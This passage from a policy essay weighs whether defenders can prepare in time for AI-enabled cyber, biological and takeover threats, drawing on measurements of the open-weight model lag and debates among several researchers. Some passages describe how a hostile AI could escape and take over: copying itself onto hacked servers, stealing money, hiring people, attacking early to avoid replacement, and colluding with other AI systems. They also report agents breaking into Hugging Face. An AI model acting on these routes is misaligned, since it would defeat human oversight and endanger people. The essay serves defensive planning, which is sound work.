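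The last row looks encouraging, but it depends on several governments and companies acting quickly before anyone has been harmed. Even then, most old controllers would have only a firewall, and a dangerous buyer could still order DNA from a supplier that doesn't sell to the US.

### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why defenders get a head start. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. A model that can help a beginner attack a power grid may at first need one of the world's largest computing clusters, then run on a gaming laptop a few years later. The time in between is the adaptation buffer, in which defenders can prepare for something they know is coming.

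In 2025, Toner responded to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists permanently by tracking chips, guarding models against theft and building in safeguards. Toner thinks this could work only for a while. If bomb-makers needed less uranium every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* adds that even nuclear controls, which have a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, needed decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

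Toner instead wants to lengthen the buffer at both ends. Developers can delay the open release of a dangerous ability, and better forecasts can give defenders earlier warning of it. A forecast that comes six months earlier gives defenders as much extra time as a six-month delay, if people act on it. This builds on *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which sets out an approach to reducing the harm done by an AI ability that has already spread.

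Researchers can estimate the buffer from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter without supervision. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two such models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short security tasks, the best open model matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

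The latest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a Chinese model whose weights became public in November. It matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. That is a lag of about five months, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

Other measurements are similar:

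| Estimate | Months | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 | General ability |
| Amazon's Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 6 | General ability |
| Average since January 2026, as of May | 4 | General ability |
| AISI, July and December 2026 | 4–7 | Cyberattacks |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 | Cyberattacks |
| Cotra's window | About 12 | From AI that automates AI research to AI beyond human control |

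The figures for Kimi and Ergo come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and the average comes from Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). The October estimate is from Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The lag may be longer on tasks that developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones.

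An attacker also needs a computer that can run the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best AI within a year. Amateurs may therefore get the ability a few months later than organised criminals, who can rent large computers.

With tenfold AI help, the software package takes 5.3 months. If the true lag is equally likely to be anywhere between four and seven months, defenders have a 57% chance of finishing in time. If they had done the slow work on tests in advance, they would need only 3.8 months and would finish in time in every case. The equipment package would be more than a year late even if the lag were seven months.

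Project Glasswing is a first real test of such a head start. Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview in April 2026. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at attacks as Mythos Preview, the head start lasted about seven months, until Kimi's weights became public in November. By then, open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Large companies did much better, so the result depended mostly on who had the staff to use the time.

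### Cotra's window and the speed of AI progress

Cotra's estimate is of the window for a different danger. This window opens when AI can do most of the research that improves AI, and closes when the resulting systems are too powerful to control. In the podcast she took 12 months as the default but also mentioned two years and six. Wiblin, who interviewed her, summarises the window as "perhaps a year or less". She thinks 12 months is "just not enough time" to get everything in order, and would like governments and companies to stretch it to ten years or more. Ten years would be enough for all three packages.

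The window is also useful only if the AI available during it can do defensive work. Cotra worries that the first systems to speed up AI research might be good at little else. The leading company might also keep its best model to itself, or charge more than defenders can pay. She suggests that charities own computer chips, or shares that rise with the price of computing, so they can still afford AI labour when demand is high. Charities would also need to make decisions faster. At Open Philanthropy, a grant proposal could pass through up to four layers of approval, which would be far too slow for spending a billion dollars within a few months.

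The evaluator METR, where Cotra now works, measures how long a task AI can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. They express it as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours. The doubling time isn't itself a head start, but it gives an idea of how much stronger attackers' AI may become while defenders work:

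Growth = 2^(months / 3.6)

AI could handle tasks 2.8 times as long by the end of a 5.3-month software package. After the 29 months of the equipment package, the factor would be about 270, which turns 27 hours into more than three years of full-time work. Nobody knows if the trend will last that long, but a utility should at least expect its new controllers to face much stronger attackers than its engineers had in mind when they ordered the equipment.

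METR's trend looks reliable as a description of its own tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that several other ways of handling the human times change the doubling time by less than 10%, though the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Real work is messier than the tests, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those seen at OpenAI and 41 times those seen at Google, and the gap was growing.

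Faster progress could also shorten the buffer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found abilities advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Open models have trailed the frontier by about eight points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, or about four months. If the gap stayed at eight points while progress became twice as fast, the lag would fall to two months. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the software package would then not be finished in time unless people had done some of the slow work beforehand.

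The open-weight lag also gives no protection when a company loses control of its own newest model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Toner describes the adaptation buffer as an answer to people who misuse AI, but is much less confident that adapting will work against AI that is trying to take over.

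### Will the slow steps stay slow?

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steven Byrnes (2022) doubts that well-behaved AI could protect the world from hostile AI, even if it were as powerful. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Byrnes argues that attack is often easier than defence, that people won't trust even good AI with enough power, and that defenders lack the resources. Byrnes expects better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society to fall short. The remaining options are drastic, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, and Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to carry them out.

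*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* develops the legal side of this argument. A hostile AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, steal money and hire people with it. A defensive AI has an owner who is liable for what it does. It can find a security hole in a stranger's router within seconds, but it needs the stranger's permission to fix it. Police might let their own AI go further, but only within their country and where the law allows. Defenders have some advantages, including legitimately obtained money, public trust and help from the authorities.

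If an attacker can take over by winning in a single field, such as hacking or biology, defenders also have to hold every field. With five fields and an independent 90% chance of holding each one, the chance of holding all five is 59%.

The calculation partly supports Byrnes. Law, distrust and cost account for 9.2 of the 27.2 months that the equipment package still takes when AI works instantly, and for nearly all of the 50.5 months in the disease package. To show that defence is hopeless, Byrnes would need evidence that governments keep these delays even when the danger is obvious. The COVID-19 vaccines are evidence against this, since governments removed most of the usual idle time. But they did so after the disease had begun to spread, and a buildout needs the same urgency before an attack. Byrnes would also have to show that the remaining gaps would allow a worldwide disaster, not only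 a series of serious local ones.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expects the slow steps to speed up too. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises a scenario in which an AI covers the land with factories and then kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from AI in this scenario. He argues that if the strongest AI can build all those factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put air filters, germ-killing lamps and virus detectors in ordinary buildings.

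Buterin estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so these measures would lower that average to 0.8 and the disease would die out.

That result depends on nearly everyone having the protection. If each measure reached only half the population, and people mixed at random, the three together would reduce the spread by a factor of 2.9. Someone with measles would still infect about five others. With a disease that each infected person normally passes to three others, each would infect about one, which is a big improvement but may not be enough to stop the disease.

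In Buterin's scenario, AI also speeds up factories and installation. If both went ten times as fast, the equipment package would take 12.9 months instead of 29.1, most of it spent waiting for a budget and a tender. The DNA agreement would take as long as before. Buterin would therefore have to show that defenders can get early access to the new factories and robots, and that governments will also decide faster. He accepts that some of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short schedule today, and still favours slowing the development of superintelligent AI.

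The defences may not have to be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail may deter it. This reasoning is weaker for an AI with little to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model which expects its developers to replace it within months might attack at the first opportunity, even if it would probably fail. Some terrorists would be equally hard to deter.

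### Can defences grow step by step?

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra published in April 2025, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that society can build its defences gradually, much as a body builds immunity. He thinks weak models should spread first, so that people meet small versions of each problem and improve their defences as the models get stronger. A policy of keeping all dangerous AI locked away might work for years, but if it ever failed, people would face a very strong model without having dealt with weaker ones. He therefore wants people to assume that any model could escape and copy itself, and to make that survivable.

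He also expects AI to change the world slowly, because it can learn much of what it needs only by doing real jobs in real organisations. On this view, defenders never have to rush the whole buildout at once, because each round only has to deal with a slightly stronger attacker.

A head start can work if defenders finish one round before the next generation of AI reveals many more flaws. The software package takes 5.3 months with tenfold help from AI, while the task length METR measures doubles every 3.6 months. Defenders can overlap the rounds, so each one can take longer than 3.6 months, but they have to repair flaws as fast as new ones come in. The developers of BPF in Linux have kept up, but the maintainers on Anthropic's dashboard, taken together, have not.

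In 2025, Narayanan thought the world was in a fairly good position on cybersecurity. The flood of serious flaws in October 2026 tested that view. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the people who respond to security emergencies were under strain, but says this "seems like the system working", because more people and money were going into repairs. Lambert expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. The evidence so far fits Narayanan's view much better for large technology companies than for volunteers and hospitals.

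Narayanan named several observations that would change his mind. One is a shift in the balance towards attackers as AI improves, which he wants to measure with regular contests between automated attackers and defenders. Another is evidence that AI companies are letting their systems run teams, choose suppliers and move large sums of money. He considers pandemics a vulnerability even without AI, and wants governments to spend heavily on protection against them and control laboratory materials more strictly.

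Cotra agrees that a gradual path would be safer, but doubts that companies will follow it. They might use their best AI mainly to build better AI, and sell only enough products to keep investors happy. The public would then see small changes for years, followed by a very large one. She points out that the first disaster could happen before the last hospital adopts AI, since criminals don't wait for regulators. Defenders also can't simply set some AI systems to guard others, because badly aligned systems might cooperate against people.

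Narayanan would have to show that strong models reach the public in small steps, and that the slowest important defenders can keep up with them. Cotra has to show that people can tell years in advance which long-lead items they will need. If AI surpasses human experts in the early 2030s, as she expects, disposable respirators bought in 2026 might expire just before people needed them. She therefore favours things that last, such as reusable respirators, spare factory capacity and trained staff.

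### Attackers have to wait too

Attackers also depend on the physical world, and any time they lose there gives defenders longer to prepare. Defenders are in time if

Required head start ≤ available head start + attackers' delay

The equipment package requires a head start of 29 months, and the open-weight lag is five months, so defenders would finish in time only if attackers needed another 24 months after getting a capable model. Hackers need far less time, because they can download the model in hours and rent a computer to run it. In AISI's tests, an attempt to break into the simulated network cost an estimated $46 with one open model and $1.19 with another. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. The Next Web quotes a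 critic of open releases who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

Some cyberattacks take longer. To damage a particular power station, an attacker may have to study its equipment and build a copy to practise on. Firewalls can add to this work. But many targets run the same software, and an attacker who wants to cause as much damage as possible can choose the easier ones.

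The reply is much stronger for biological weapons. An attacker has to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and do difficult work by hand. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and tried for several years in the early 1990s to make biological weapons. As far as anyone knows, those weapons killed nobody. In 1993 the cult spread anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but it used a harmless vaccine strain. Narayanan asks whether a lack of advice from a model is what holds such groups back. If practical skill matters more, AI may shorten their work by much less than it shortens the design of a virus.

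Even so, the disease package takes 51 months, so with a five-month lag it would be ready in time only if attackers needed almost four more years. Some groups would need that long, but others might not. Attackers can also start early, as defenders can, by setting up a laboratory before a capable model is available. A government's weapons programme may already have the staff and equipment.

An AI trying to take over by itself would probably face the longest delays. At first it would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Cotra estimates that this dependence would last perhaps a year or two after AI had surpassed human experts. An AI that aimed to survive without people would have to wait until the dependence ended, or keep enough people working for it. But it could do great harm sooner, and it could use the wait to gain influence by legal means, which defenders might have no right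 to stop.

Defenders can make these delays longer. DNA suppliers can screen orders, laboratories can control who uses their equipment, and cloud companies can check who rents their largest computers. These measures often take less time than protecting every possible target. Each large DNA supplier that starts screening before the US rule takes full effect lengthens an attacker's search.
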